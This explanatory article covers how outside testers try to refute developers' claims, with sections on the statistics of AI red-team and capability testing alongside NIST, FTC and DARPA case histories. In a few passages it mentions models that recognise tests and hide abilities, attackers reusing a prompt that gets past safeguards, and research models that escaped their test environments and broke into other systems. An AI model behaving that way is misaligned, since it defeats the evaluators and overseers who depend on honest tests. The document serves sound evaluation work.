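# How Governments and Outside Testers Try to Refute AI Developers' Claims

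## What it means to test a claim by trying to refute it

Developers of advanced technology make claims that buyers and governments cannot easily check, such as that a quantum computer will pay for itself within a decade or that an AI model will not help anyone build a weapon. Some public bodies and outside laboratories test such claims by trying to show that they are false. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, announced one such program, the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI), in July 2024. Joe Altepeter, then its manager, promised to "do our best to disprove anybody who steps through our door" in an interview for Breaking Defense's *DARPA 'quantum skeptic' challenges industry*. A company whose plans held up would gain an advocate inside the government who could tell other agencies that DARPA had tried to break the design and failed. That endorsement would be only as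 strong as DARPA's attempt, because a careless attempt could fail to break even a flawed design.

Besides DARPA, three public bodies do much of this work. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US national standards laboratory, part of the Commerce Department. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the AI testing unit within NIST. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the British government's AI testing body.

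Falsification means testing a claim by looking for a result that would show it to be false. Measurement, by contrast, needs no claim. An announcement of draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes automated benchmark tests as "a common measurement instrument". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators use to compare systems. A model's score of 62% refutes a claim only if the developer has claimed a higher score, such as 80%. Certification does involve a claim, but the certifier makes it, vouching to others that a product meets a standard. Someone who tries and fails to refute a developer's claim can vouch only that this attempt, with these means, found nothing. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a code for safety research with this weaker goal. It would let outsiders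 inspect and contest a claim, but it expressly does not certify that any system is safe.

Real programs mix these activities. QBI relies on independent verification and validation (IV&V), in which a team outside the developer checks that a system matches its design and does its intended job. DARPA's final question to each company is whether its machine can be "constructed as designed and operated as intended". This is a certifier's question, but Altepeter approached it by looking for flaws.

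### Popper's asymmetry and Mayo's severe test

The standard defence of this method is the philosopher Karl Popper's *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959). A general law such as "there is no perpetual motion machine" covers more cases than anyone can inspect, so no number of observations that agree with it can prove it, but one working machine would refute it. The reverse is true of a claim that something exists. One white raven would prove that there are white ravens, but no search, however long, could disprove it. When a theory passes a test, Popper held only that investigators have so far found no reason to discard it.

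Popper also conceded that refutation is never conclusive. A prediction follows from a theory together with assumptions about the experiment, so a failed prediction shows only that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is wrong. The theory's defenders can always say that the results are unreliable or that the conflict is only apparent. In response, Popper proposed a rule that scientific procedures should not protect any statement against falsification.

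Popper asked for "severe" tests, but the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo complains in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) that he never adequately defined the word. On Mayo's definition, a claim has passed a severe test if the test probably would have found flaws in the claim, had there been any. At a minimum, agreement between the data and the claim is not evidence for the claim if the method was practically guaranteed to produce that agreement, a situation Mayo calls "bad evidence, no test".

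The book's example is a scandal at Duke University, where more than 100 patients signed up between 2007 and 2010 for trials that used a prediction model by Anil Potti and Joseph Nevins to match chemotherapy to tumors. The usual check on such a model is to hold back some of the data and see how well the model predicts it. A student later disclosed that the developers had removed over half of the original samples and kept only those that fitted best. When Baggerly and Coombes, two researchers at another cancer center, kept the held-back data properly separate, the predictions were no better than chance. Potti dismissed their result because they had not used his method. But his method was unlikely to expose a bad model, so passing it was not evidence that the model worked.

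Severity is a property of a claim and a test together, and it is different from how probable the claim is. Mayo notes that physicists thought the Higgs particle likely to exist long before anyone had tested for it well. The definition also gives test designers a goal. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, a 2026 paper, presents a procedure for testing the claim that an algorithm predicts what its makers intended. The procedure is designed to catch, with high probability, algorithms that do not.

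### "Can" and "never"

A capability claim states that a system can do a certain task, usually at some success rate. A safety claim states that a system will not do a certain harmful thing, or that nobody can make it do so. Roughly, a capability claim is like Popper's example of saying that a white raven exists, which one such raven would prove, and a safety claim is like his example of saying that no perpetual motion machine exists, which one such machine would refute.

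One clean success establishes that a model can do something, but a failure is hard to interpret because the model may lack the ability or the tester may have failed to draw it out. Evaluators use the term *elicitation* for the prompts, tools, computing budget and number of attempts used to draw out a model's best performance. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, reports that for some tasks that models carry out as agents, the evaluation group METR found that changes in elicitation affected results much more than changes of model version did. It concludes that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation describes only a test configuration. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adds that failure on a task does not imply that the model lacks the competence.

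A single harmful answer refutes the safety claim "the model never does this", however many refusals came before it, and no number of refusals proves the claim. A tester can therefore keep looking for a harmful answer, whereas with a capability claim the developer can keep blaming the tester's prompts when the model fails.

Developers often argue that a model is safe because it cannot do something dangerous. This claim is about capability, but it takes the form of a "never". Weak elicitation therefore favors the developer, because a test that fails to bring out an ability makes the model look safer. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) formalizes this problem. Behavioral tests can set a lower bound on a capability, but they set no upper bound unless the model cooperates, because a capable model can act exactly like one that lacks the ability.

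A capability claim is much easier to refute if it includes a number. Suppose a developer says that a model solves 70% of a certain kind of task with a certain setup. If that is true, the model would solve 50 or fewer of 100 randomly drawn tasks less than once in ten thousand such tests. A vague claim gives testers no such result to look for. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, tells readers to ask what the developer claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. The guide distinguishes a *criterion*, such as accuracy at arithmetic, which a test can measure directly, from a *construct*, such as intelligence, which it cannot. Its main example is GPQA, a respected benchmark of science questions. A high score supports a claim about answering such questions, but companies often present it as proof of reasoning in general. No single result would refute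 that larger claim, which is a reason to distrust it.

Successes can also mislead, which is why the word "clean" matters. *Contamination* is the presence of test tasks or their answers in a model's training data, which inflates its score. NIST warns that even when a benchmark is newer than the model, an agent may find answers during the test, either online or in a file left in the test environment. A *held-out* benchmark, whose tasks stay hidden from developers, addresses the contamination of training data. NIST began such a program in July 2026, running volunteered models on unseen data in a sealed environment.

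Testing AI models raises a further difficulty that has no close counterpart in Popper. A model may recognize that it is being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*, and this may change how it behaves. Meta's model Muse Spark flagged public benchmarks as likely tests 19.8% of the time and Meta's internal ones 2.0% of the time, according to *What Meta's Muse Spark Report Reveals About LLM Benchmarks*, a summary of Meta's April 2026 safety report by the vendor Kili Technology. A model that recognizes a test might behave better than usual or hide an ability, so passing is weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

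### Two calculations

Suppose a tester sends a model 300 independent requests and gets no harmful answer. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. A model with a 1% failure rate would therefore pass the test about 4.9% of the time, so the test puts a 95% upper confidence limit of roughly 1% on the failure rate. For n requests with no harmful answer, the limit is the p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n.

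This is the *rule of three*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to use it when reporting a series of operations with no deaths. They stated it for series of more than 30 operations.

The same 300 clean answers are a severe test of one claim and hardly a test of another. They probe "the failure rate is below 1%" well, because a higher rate would very probably have shown itself. They barely probe "the failure rate is below one in 10,000": a model failing at exactly that rate would pass 97% of the time, and would still give about 100 harmful answers in a million requests. To get the upper limit down to one in 10,000, a tester needs 29,956 clean trials, as Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates. (Red-teaming is testing by simulated attack.)

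Kaur argues more broadly against dismissing clean results. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, can help distinguish a model that fails 1% of the time from one that fails half as often. By Kaur's figures, a test with no failures favors the lower rate by about 14 to 1. A single failure still favors it by about 7 to 1, since a model with the higher rate would be expected to fail about five times. But that single failure refutes the claim that the model never fails, so the value of a result depends on the claim being tested. It also depends on how rare the harm is. For failure rates near one in 10,000, a test of the same size with no failures shifts the odds by under 3%.

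In the capability case, suppose a model solves a task 5% of the time. A tester who allows one attempt will nearly always report that the model cannot do it. With 20 attempts, the chance that all of them fail is still 0.95^20, or 36%, and the tester needs 59 attempts to bring that chance below 5%. How much a 5% success rate matters depends on the task. Someone who can easily check whether each answer works, as when breaking into a computer, can keep trying until one does.

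Repetition matters for safety claims too. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) tested models by sending them the same prompts repeatedly at fixed settings. Every model failed some of the time, so even three refusals did not show that a prompt was harmless.

### When an adversary chooses the inputs

The rule of three assumes that the test requests are independent draws from the same population as the requests the system will meet in use. An attacker breaks that assumption. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 gets past a model's safeguards, meaning the training, filters and account checks that should stop it from helping with harmful requests. A random test of 300 prompts will almost certainly miss it. But an attacker learns from each refusal, and once he finds the prompt that works, he sends it every time and perhaps posts it online.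 The failure rate on his requests is then close to 100%. Kaur states the general result that a test with no failures bounds the failure rate only for the kind of inputs tested, unless some assumption links those inputs to real use.

Prompts within a test can also fail to be independent, because benchmark writers often produce many of them from a few templates. If 300 prompts come in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between answers within a family, a standard correction counts them as about 158 independent prompts, and the upper limit rises from 1% to nearly 2%. By Kaur's count, an expert who sends a hundred probes, adjusting each based on the last answer, has run one trial.

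That one trial can still be strong evidence. Suppose a type of attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is safe go up ninefold. For a harm that occurs once in a thousand requests, a fixed benchmark would need roughly 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to match that. The 90% is what Mayo calls severity, the probability that the test would have found the flaw. A tester can estimate it by running the attack on a *positive control*, a model already known to have the weakness. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their attacks succeed on them. The estimate will be too high if the model under test recognizes the attack as a test and the control does not.

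### What to settle before the test

Potti's excuse, that the critics had not used his method, is sometimes a fair one. A tester who gives an AI model poor tools really has not tested what the developer claimed. The way to tell a fair complaint from an escape is to make both sides commit themselves beforehand. Popper thought a severe test possible only when a theory is definite enough that nobody can smuggle in new assumptions afterwards. For an AI model, that means settling at least the following:

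- The model version, including any safeguards around it. Otherwise a developer can answer a bad result by saying that the product has since changed.
- The tools: whether the model may run code, search the web or use other software. Web access may be essential to the task, or may hand the model the answers.
- The budget of attempts, computing and time, for the reason that the 5% example shows.
- The scoring rule. NIST describes models that crashed servers with crude flooding attacks instead of exploiting the intended weakness, which a careless automated scorer would count as success. On the safety side, a stricter judge of what is harmful raises the measured failure rate of an unchanged model.
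- The result that would refute the claim, something that *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, also asks developers to state.

Rubin (2025) argues that preregistration, the practice of publishing an analysis plan in advance, does not help readers judge a test's severity in Mayo's sense if researchers may then depart from the plan, because each departure changes the error rate by an unknown amount. That is a sound reason to allow few departures. In a dispute between a developer and a tester, though, a written plan at least lets a third party see which side departed from it.

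Official guidance is more settled on how to measure AI systems than on how to attack them. A July 2026 best-practice document from an international network of government AI testers (NAAIMES, 2026) excludes safeguard testing.

### Why outsiders

All of this assumes a tester who wants to find the flaw. Developers have reasons not to look for it, and they hold most of the evidence. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, an August 2026 editorial in *Science*, the security researcher Thorsten Holz wrote that the most important findings about frontier AI "are also the hardest to verify". That summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had escaped their test environments and broken into other organizations' systems. Holz credited the companies for reporting this, but pointed out that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified the incidents.

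Publishing more would only partly help. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) accepts that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential, and argues that outside auditors should have deep, secure access to them. Such access makes testing fairer and also affects what a test can show. An outsider who can only prompt the finished product may well refute a safety claim, since one harmful answer is enough, but is badly placed to show that the model lacks an ability, because the developer can elicit more from it.

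Outside checks were still rare in the research literature in 2026. Navaie searched ten papers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, for any mention of an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of the paper's main claim, and found none. With only ten papers, that result is compatible with up to 28% of alignment papers mentioning such a check.

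## Battery additives and face recognition: a US standards laboratory contradicts sellers

NIST was already testing sellers' claims under its earlier name, the National Bureau of Standards. Its best-known refutation concerned AD-X2, a powder that a small company in Oakland, California, began selling in the late 1940s as a treatment for worn-out batteries. The bureau tested AD-X2 repeatedly and found it worthless. The seller kept his business anyway. The Commerce Department dismissed the bureau's director, then reinstated him after scientists protested.

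### A powder with satisfied customers

If a lead-acid battery stays discharged for a long time, the fine crystals of lead sulfate on its plates grow into a hard mass that the acid can barely reach. A "sulfated" battery gives little current and is difficult to charge. The brochure for AD-X2 promised to restore about 70% of discarded sulfated batteries. Its seller, Jess Ritchie, was a self-taught engineer who had worked as a bulldozer operator, but his consultant, Merle Randall, was a well-known chemist from the University of California. According to NIST's history of the affair, *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, analysts at the bureau found that AD-X2 was a mixture of two common salts, sodium sulfate and magnesium sulfate. The bureau's battery scientists had tested both salts in the 1920s and seen no benefit.

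Ritchie had many satisfied customers, some of them experienced battery technicians. But slow charging, which his instructions recommended, can revive a sulfated battery without the powder. Customers who treated all their batteries could not know how they would have performed without it. Astin, the bureau's director, later told senators that a fleet owner's experience would mean something if he had treated half his batteries and used both halves the same way. The testimonials were not a test in Mayo's sense, because slow charging would have satisfied many customers even if the powder did nothing.

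The bureau had to prove a negative. Whenever one experiment showed no benefit, Ritchie could say that a different one would. In 1951 the bureau complained to a senator that AD-X2's distributors kept changing their objection, saying first that the bureau refused to test the product, then that laboratory tests were insignificant, and then that laboratory tests did matter but the bureau's did not.

The bureau had given them some reason to be suspicious. George Vinal, its head of battery research, tested AD-X2 for his own information in January 1949. Five months later he was still telling the National Better Business Bureau, a business-funded group that campaigned against false advertising, that the bureau tested commercial products only when a government agency asked. In 1950 the bureau let the group name AD-X2 in a bulletin, despite its own long-standing policy of not condemning particular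 brands.

### The test of June 1952

By early 1952 the Post Office and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, had both asked for new tests, and 28 senators had written to the bureau. Allen Astin, the bureau's acting director, agreed to use a procedure that Ritchie had proposed. Before the test, Astin wrote to Ritchie that if it did not show that the product was useful, he would expect Ritchie to concede that nobody had demonstrated its value. If it did, the bureau would change its position.

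The National Bureau of Standards' *Report on Battery Additives* (1953) describes the test. The bureau obtained 25 heavy-duty batteries that had been in wet storage at a Navy depot for about four years. Nine had faulty plates. Ritchie approved the other 16, which a battery shop rewired as 32 six-volt batteries. Astin and one helper from outside the battery laboratory used a table of random numbers to choose half of them, and added the powder with nobody else present. Only Astin knew which batteries had received it. His staff charged all 32 for about four days, then discharged 22 of them, starting at 300 amperes, a load like that of cranking an engine. Nine judges, including Ritchie, inspected plates from the other ten without knowing which batteries had been treated.

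The judges could not tell the two groups apart. The treated batteries delivered 208.3 watt-hours on average and the untreated ones 205.9, a difference that chance could easily explain. At 300 amperes the untreated batteries did slightly better, with 132.5 watt-hours against 126.0, and this difference was statistically significant.

Random assignment let the bureau's statisticians calculate how easily chance could produce such differences. Charging a battery raises the specific gravity of its acid (its density relative to water). In a test of ten trays of batteries, the average rise was 0.214 for the five untreated trays and 0.198 for the five treated ones. If the powder had no effect, each tray would have shown the same rise whichever group it was in. There are 252 ways to divide ten trays into two groups of five, and only seven give the untreated group a total at least as high as the one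 observed. The probability of such a result by chance is therefore 7/252, or 2.8%, and it doubles to 5.6% if equally large differences in the other direction also count. This is modest evidence that the powder slightly hindered charging.

The test was also sensitive enough to detect a real benefit, so it was severe in Mayo's sense for old sulfated batteries of this kind. In five trays, one battery in each pair had received the powder. The treated batteries delivered an average of 0.84 watt-hours less than the untreated ones, with a standard error of 1.5 watt-hours. If the powder had improved output by even 5%, or about ten watt-hours, the test would very probably have detected it.

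Ritchie rejected the result over a change to his procedure, which required testers to replace some acid with water whenever the specific gravity passed 1.280. The National Bureau of Standards had objected that the powder itself raised the specific gravity, so treated batteries might get extra water when untreated ones did not, which would spoil the comparison. Astin believed that the two sides had agreed, a few days before the test, to use a limit of 1.325 and apply any adjustment to every battery on the same charging line. Ritchie later denied having agreed, called the change "a ruinous deviation" and counted nine other changes to his procedure. The bureau replied that his representative had been present throughout and that he had never asked to stop the test. The bureau had the better technical argument, but it had not put the compromise in writing, so outsiders could not check whether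 Ritchie had agreed to it.

A second laboratory then seemed to contradict the bureau. In December 1952 the Senate's small business committee publicized tests from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), along with a statement by Keith Laidler, a chemist who had worked for Ritchie. Laidler said the tests completely supported the seller's claims, but MIT had reached no conclusion about the product's commercial value. When the bureau repeated the work, it could confirm only one of eight reported effects, that treated batteries formed smaller bubbles while charging. This happened only in very weak acid, and an ordinary mixture of the two salts had the same effect.

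### The dismissal of Allen Astin

The Post Office declared Ritchie's mail-order business fraudulent on February 24, 1953, and began returning his mail to its senders. Astin's superior in the new Eisenhower administration was the secretary of commerce, Sinclair Weeks, a businessman. The postmaster general suspended the order after three days at the request of Weeks and a senator. Weeks's assistant secretary, Craig Sheaffer, told the bureau to stop giving out information on battery additives, and on March 24 he asked for Astin's resignation. A week later Weeks told the Senate committee that the bureau was not "sufficiently objective" because it discounted "the play of the market place".

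Weeks also had a better argument, which was that a small firm had little chance against the government if the bureau was wrong. The bureau was not a regulator, but its findings could lead other agencies to stop a company's mail or advertising. This was a good reason to have outsiders review a disputed result. Astin had already written to Weeks urging him to bring in the National Academy of Sciences, but Weeks had not answered.

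On April 3, employees arriving at the bureau found two dozen carnations at the gate with a card reading "In memory of Dr. A.V. Astin", as History Today's *AD-X2* recounts. As many as 400 staff members threatened to quit. The head of the bureau's weapons work warned that losing people would set back the country's guided missile program. The Federation of American Scientists and the American Physical Society protested publicly. Weeks now wanted the academy to review the battery tests, but its president, Detlev Bronk, refused unless Astin stayed at least temporarily. On April 17, the day before the resignation was to take effect, Weeks agreed to let him stay. He reinstated Astin fully in August.

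In October 1953, the academy's committee reported that the bureau's battery testing was excellent and that the data were adequate to support the position that AD-X2 was without merit. It recommended that the bureau run no more tests of the additive.

Ritchie nevertheless won both regulatory cases. The Post Office cancelled its fraud order in August 1953, citing conflicting scientific testimony and a lack of proof that he intended to deceive. The FTC brought its own complaint in 1954. After 103 hearing sessions, an examiner ruled that the testimony of satisfied users counterbalanced the laboratory evidence, and the full commission dismissed the complaint in 1956. The FTC did not order Ritchie to stop until 1960, after he began advertising AD-X2 as government-tested and approved.

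The affair shows that a commerce secretary could suppress a test result without disproving it. An earlier secretary, Henry Wallace, had also interfered in 1946, when he retracted a letter in which the bureau's director had said that a waterproofing paint called Aquella was no better than its competitors. The governor of Georgia had complained on behalf of people who hoped to distribute the paint. As far as NIST could determine, nobody ever lifted the 1953 ban on distributing the bureau's battery publications. The bureau's full report on AD-X2 was marked for release only by the Commerce Department, and a stamp on it shows that NIST's director approved it for public release in October 2015.

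Leverage from outside the department saved Astin. Weeks needed the academy's cooperation, and the bureau's weapons scientists could easily find better-paid jobs in industry. A less prominent laboratory might have had neither advantage. CAISI, which the government placed limits on in 2026, belongs to the same department. After the affair, a committee of outside scientists recommended that the secretary and the director divide responsibility for commercial tests, to keep the bureau out of politics. The bureau eventually stopped testing commercial products of this kind.

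### Face recognition on NIST's own images

NIST's later tests of face recognition software avoid several of the problems it had with AD-X2. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018) describes how developers voluntarily submit their algorithms and NIST runs them on collections of images that it keeps itself, including visa photographs, police mugshots and pictures from border crossings. NIST was thus running a held-out benchmark long before its 2026 program for AI models. Because NIST runs every algorithm itself, developers cannot select only their best results.

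In a one-to-one test, the software decides whether two pictures show the same person. If it fails to recognize the same person in both, the error is called a false non-match. If it accepts two different people as one, the error is a false match. The software gives each pair a similarity score and declares a match if the score is above a set threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. A vendor could therefore advertise a very low rate of either error by moving the threshold, so a fair ranking has to compare false non-match rates at the same false match rate.

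NIST names the developers and updates the results as new algorithms arrive. Its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) lists at most two algorithms per developer, which keeps a company from filling the table with versions of one product. By March 2023 the one-to-one test had received 702 submissions from 255 providers, according to *FRVT 1:1 Verification*, a page by Neurotechnology, one of the vendors. The program was still running in October 2026. NIST states that naming a product in these reports is not an endorsement, a position it inherited from the bureau.

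### Evidence before the claim

The FTC drew such a conclusion in December 2024, when it announced a case against IntelliVision, a California company whose software let people unlock home security systems with their faces. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, the company told trade customers that its software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. On its website, the company claimed that the software had "zero gender or racial bias" and had been trained on millions of faces.

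IntelliVision had submitted algorithms to NIST in 2019, 2022 and 2023. NIST's public results showed that the algorithms' error rates differed by sex and by region of birth. None of the algorithms was among the 100 best on false non-match rate as of December 19, 2023. The FTC also alleged that the company had trained its software on images of only about 100,000 people and then generated variants of those images.

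The results on sex and region of birth refute the claim of zero bias, since any real difference in error rates contradicts it. The ranking is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the complaint gives neither the company's exact position nor the number of algorithms on the list. If the list had about as many algorithms as the 702 submitted that March, one just outside the top 100 would still have beaten roughly 85% of its competitors. A company might try to use that to defend a phrase as vague as "one of the highest".

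But the FTC did not need to settle that question. Under US law an advertiser must have a "reasonable basis" for a factual claim before making it, a doctrine that MLM Law Library traces to the commission's 1972 Pfizer decision. The FTC explains a reasonable basis as objective evidence that supports the claim, and at least as much evidence as the advertisement says there is. The commission has occasionally used its discretion to consider evidence gathered later. In the AD-X2 hearings, its lawyers lost because they had not proved the advertising false. Under the reasonable-basis rule, they can win by showing that the seller never had adequate support for the claim, which largely removes the difficulty of proving a negative.

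IntelliVision settled, so the FTC never had to prove its allegations at a hearing. NIST could not have punished the company for its advertising, but the FTC could restrict its future claims. The commissioners approved the final order 5–0 in January 2025. It forbids IntelliVision to misrepresent its software's accuracy, or to make any claim about accuracy or lack of bias without competent and reliable testing. Ritchie could complain about how the bureau applied his procedure. IntelliVision had little room to object in the same way, because it had volunteered its algorithms for a test that was the same for every vendor and whose results were already public.

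The FTC needed no government test for its 2025 case against Workado, a company that sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. It brought the case under its general power over deceptive business practices, which is also the basis for its 2026 inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI. Workado advertised 98.3% accuracy. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado sold it mainly for checking marketing copy and other everyday prose, and claimed that it also caught text from models such as Claude and GPT-4. The company ran no tests of its own on such text and relied on the students' result for academic text.

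The students had also published results for other kinds of writing. On a mix of human and AI-written non-academic text, their best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model recognized only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. The FTC's April 2025 announcement wrongly gave 53% as the tool's overall accuracy, and the complaint compares the tool to a coin toss. That comparison is too harsh. If half the test texts were human-written and both figures come from the same test, the model must have classified about 96% of the human texts correctly, since the average of 53.2 and 95.8 is 74.5, while a coin toss would have wrongly flagged half of them. Still, 74.5% is far below the 98.3% that Workado advertised, and customers could not have learned from the advertisement that nearly half of AI-written text would go undetected.

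The commissioners approved the final order 3–0 in August 2025. It requires Workado to have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about such a tool when it makes the claim. The company must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement, and send the FTC four annual compliance reports.

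## DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative

DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI) tests whether anyone can build, by 2033, a quantum computer whose computational value exceeds its cost. Nobody has built one yet, whereas IntelliVision and Workado were already selling their products when the FTC judged their claims. By October 2026, DARPA had evaluated more than 20 organizations, and six companies were in the final stage, in which a government team tests hardware. None of the six had completed that stage.

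One working machine would prove the claim, which will be false if none exists by the end of 2033. The government cannot wait until then, because it has to decide years ahead whether to order such machines and how fast to replace the encryption they could break. QBI therefore looks for flaws in companies' plans. A fatal flaw refutes that company's claim but not the general one, since another company may still succeed.

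The definition of success is also fairly loose. It doesn't specify a number of qubits or a price, so value and cost are both estimates until a machine exists. Under a literal reading, a $50 million machine that did $60 million worth of chemistry would pass. *The Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI)* (Stoutimore, 2025), a presentation by the program's deputy manager at the time, linked "scientific utility" to a value above $10 million and "industrial utility" to one above $1 billion.

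### Qubits and their errors

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each either 0 or 1. A quantum bit, or *qubit*, can be in a combination of the two, and a quantum computer operates on the joint state of many qubits. This should let it solve some problems, such as simulating molecules and breaking widely used encryption, in far fewer steps than an ordinary computer. But heat and electrical noise easily disturb qubits, and unless the qubits are protected, the resulting errors would ruin a long calculation.

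Error correction spreads the information in one *logical qubit* over many physical qubits and checks the group repeatedly for faults. It works only if the physical qubits are good enough, since each additional one brings errors of its own. Google's Willow processor passed that threshold in 2024. Enlarging the group cut the logical error rate roughly in half each time, according to *Microsoft's Majorana Qubit* (2026), an article by the quantum security consultant Marin Ivezic. At that rate, reducing errors a millionfold would take about 20 enlargements. Engineers call a computer *fault-tolerant* if its error correction can keep errors under control throughout a long calculation.

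The companies in QBI want to build fault-tolerant machines from very different technologies, including trapped ions, neutral atoms, superconducting circuits, silicon chips and light. DARPA has no common test for them, whereas NIST could run every face recognition algorithm on the same photographs. SIGNAL Media's *New DARPA Initiative Challenges the Creation of Operational Quantum Computers* reported in 2025 that the measures of success will differ with the technology. The evaluators have to work out separately for each design what would show that it cannot work.

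### Two earlier programs

QBI combines two older DARPA programs, each of which addressed half of the claim. The first, Quantum Benchmarking, addressed value. Its research teams studied what a fully working quantum computer could do that an ordinary one cannot, if such a machine "magically appeared", as DARPA's *Moving Quantum Computing from Hype to Prototype* (2024) puts it. They published papers on possible uses and the size of machine each would need. By July 2025 Stoutimore was reporting preliminary evidence that large quantum computers would be useful to industry, such as for designing corrosion-resistant materials and rocket fuels.

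DARPA was more guarded in its March 2026 call for new entrants, *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative Topic (QBIT)* (2026). It wrote that for most of the proposed uses, nobody had completed a rigorous comparison with the best methods for ordinary computers. Without that comparison, a company could build the machine it promised and still fail DARPA's definition, because a cheaper ordinary computer might do the same work.

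The other program, Underexplored Systems for Utility-Scale Quantum Computing (US2QC), examined whether anyone could build the machine. Its evaluators began working with Microsoft and PsiQuantum, a California company that makes qubits from light, at the start of 2023. In February 2025 DARPA (2025) announced that both would enter the program's last phase, after more than 50 experts had examined their designs and research plans. That phase has the same technical goals as the last stage of QBI, so DARPA now counts both companies as being in that stage. According to Stoutimore, the conventional view had been that neither had a serious chance.

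### From oral examination to hardware tests

A company applies to QBI with a short written abstract and then defends its proposal in person. Joe Altepeter, the physicist who founded the program, told Breaking Defense that he wanted half a day with each applicant to "ask really hard questions and see how you respond". Under the 2026 rules, the company presents for an hour and the evaluators question it for two. DARPA intends to send some of the questions a week ahead, which gives the company time to prepare and less excuse for a poor answer.

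Stage A lasts six months and pays up to $1 million. The company writes a report on its concept for the whole machine, and the evaluators review it in the fourth month. They then present their understanding of the design to the company, which revises the report. This gives the company a chance to correct DARPA's description of its design, and makes it harder to claim later that DARPA tested something else. The seller of AD-X2 made a similar complaint after that product's test, when he said that the bureau had altered his procedure.

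According to Stoutimore's presentation, evaluators score 50 items in 16 groups, on a five-step scale from "does not meet" to "greatly exceeds". The items cover the machine's parts, how they function together, and the company's own processes, including its supply chain and cost analysis. Separate teams of physicists examine particular points in depth, and others estimate what the machine would be worth. The physicists' work is the closest to an attempt at refutation. Evaluators can use a checklist to find that a company has overlooked cooling or wiring, but a complete design may still depend on a physical effect that does not occur.

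In Stage B, DARPA spends about a year examining what could go wrong with the company's research plan, how the company would deal with it, and which prototypes would show that it had done so. DARPA pays up to $15 million for this stage: $5 million for tasks that every company performs and up to $10 million for preparing for a possible Stage C. It limits the second part to a third of what the company spends each year on developing its machine.

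In Stage C, DARPA pays up to $300 million over a nominal three years. Evaluators test components and prototypes directly to find out whether the company can build the machine as designed and operate it as intended. Altepeter said in 2024 that DARPA would work only with companies that were outspending it at this stage. The 2026 rules cap DARPA's payments in any year at half of the company's development costs, so a company that wants $100 million in a given year has to spend at least $200 million. The cap keeps out companies that would depend mainly on DARPA's money, and it means that another funder, not necessarily a private investor, has judged the project worth paying for.

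DARPA describes its independent verification and validation (IV&V) team as the largest in the world for quantum computers. In July 2025 it had more than 293 experts from 11 organizations besides DARPA, equivalent to 137.5 full-time staff, so members spent on average a little under half their working time on it. Contractors on the team cannot be affiliated with a QBI company or its direct competitors. Altepeter also saw government pay as an advantage, telling Breaking Defense that his team was "definitely not going to get rich", while almost everyone else in the field was trying to.

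The other inducement for companies was his promise to advocate for them inside the government. For a company that hopes to sell to federal agencies, both this advocacy and the detailed criticism could be worth more than the payments. The promise also gave companies a reason to hand over data they would never publish.

### Who went on to the next stage

DARPA announced in April 2025 that it had chosen 18 companies for Stage A, though it withheld some names until their contracts were ready. *Stage B Selection* (2025) listed 11 companies for Stage B on November 6, 2025. On October 7, 2026, DARPA moved four of these to Stage C: Atom Computing, which traps arrays of neutral atoms; Diraq, an Australian maker of silicon qubits; IBM; and IonQ, which uses trapped ions. They joined Microsoft and PsiQuantum, while seven companies remained in Stage B.

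Five companies on the April list were missing in November: Alice & Bob, Atlantic Quantum, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Oxford Ionics and Rigetti. Their absence does not mean that DARPA had refuted their designs. IonQ had bought Oxford Ionics by then, and Google had bought Atlantic Quantum. DARPA also said that more teams would probably enter Stage B later. When a company finishes a stage, DARPA takes it off the list of participants until it has a contract for the next one, so an outsider cannot tell a company whose design failed from one that is still negotiating.

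The stages also do not rank the companies. Google's Willow chip was one of the field's main successes in error correction, but the company was still in Stage A on DARPA's October 2026 list. This was because Google joined later than the others, in September 2025, and the contracts run on separate schedules.

A rejection need not be final either. Atom Computing had been in US2QC with Microsoft and PsiQuantum from 2023, but DARPA eliminated it before the second phase. It entered QBI's Stage A in April 2025 and reached the last stage about 18 months later. Perhaps its design had improved or DARPA's first judgment was too harsh. Altepeter told SIGNAL Media that reopening the program could make sense, because someone DARPA had turned down might later have the answer.

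### From skepticism to a favorable forecast

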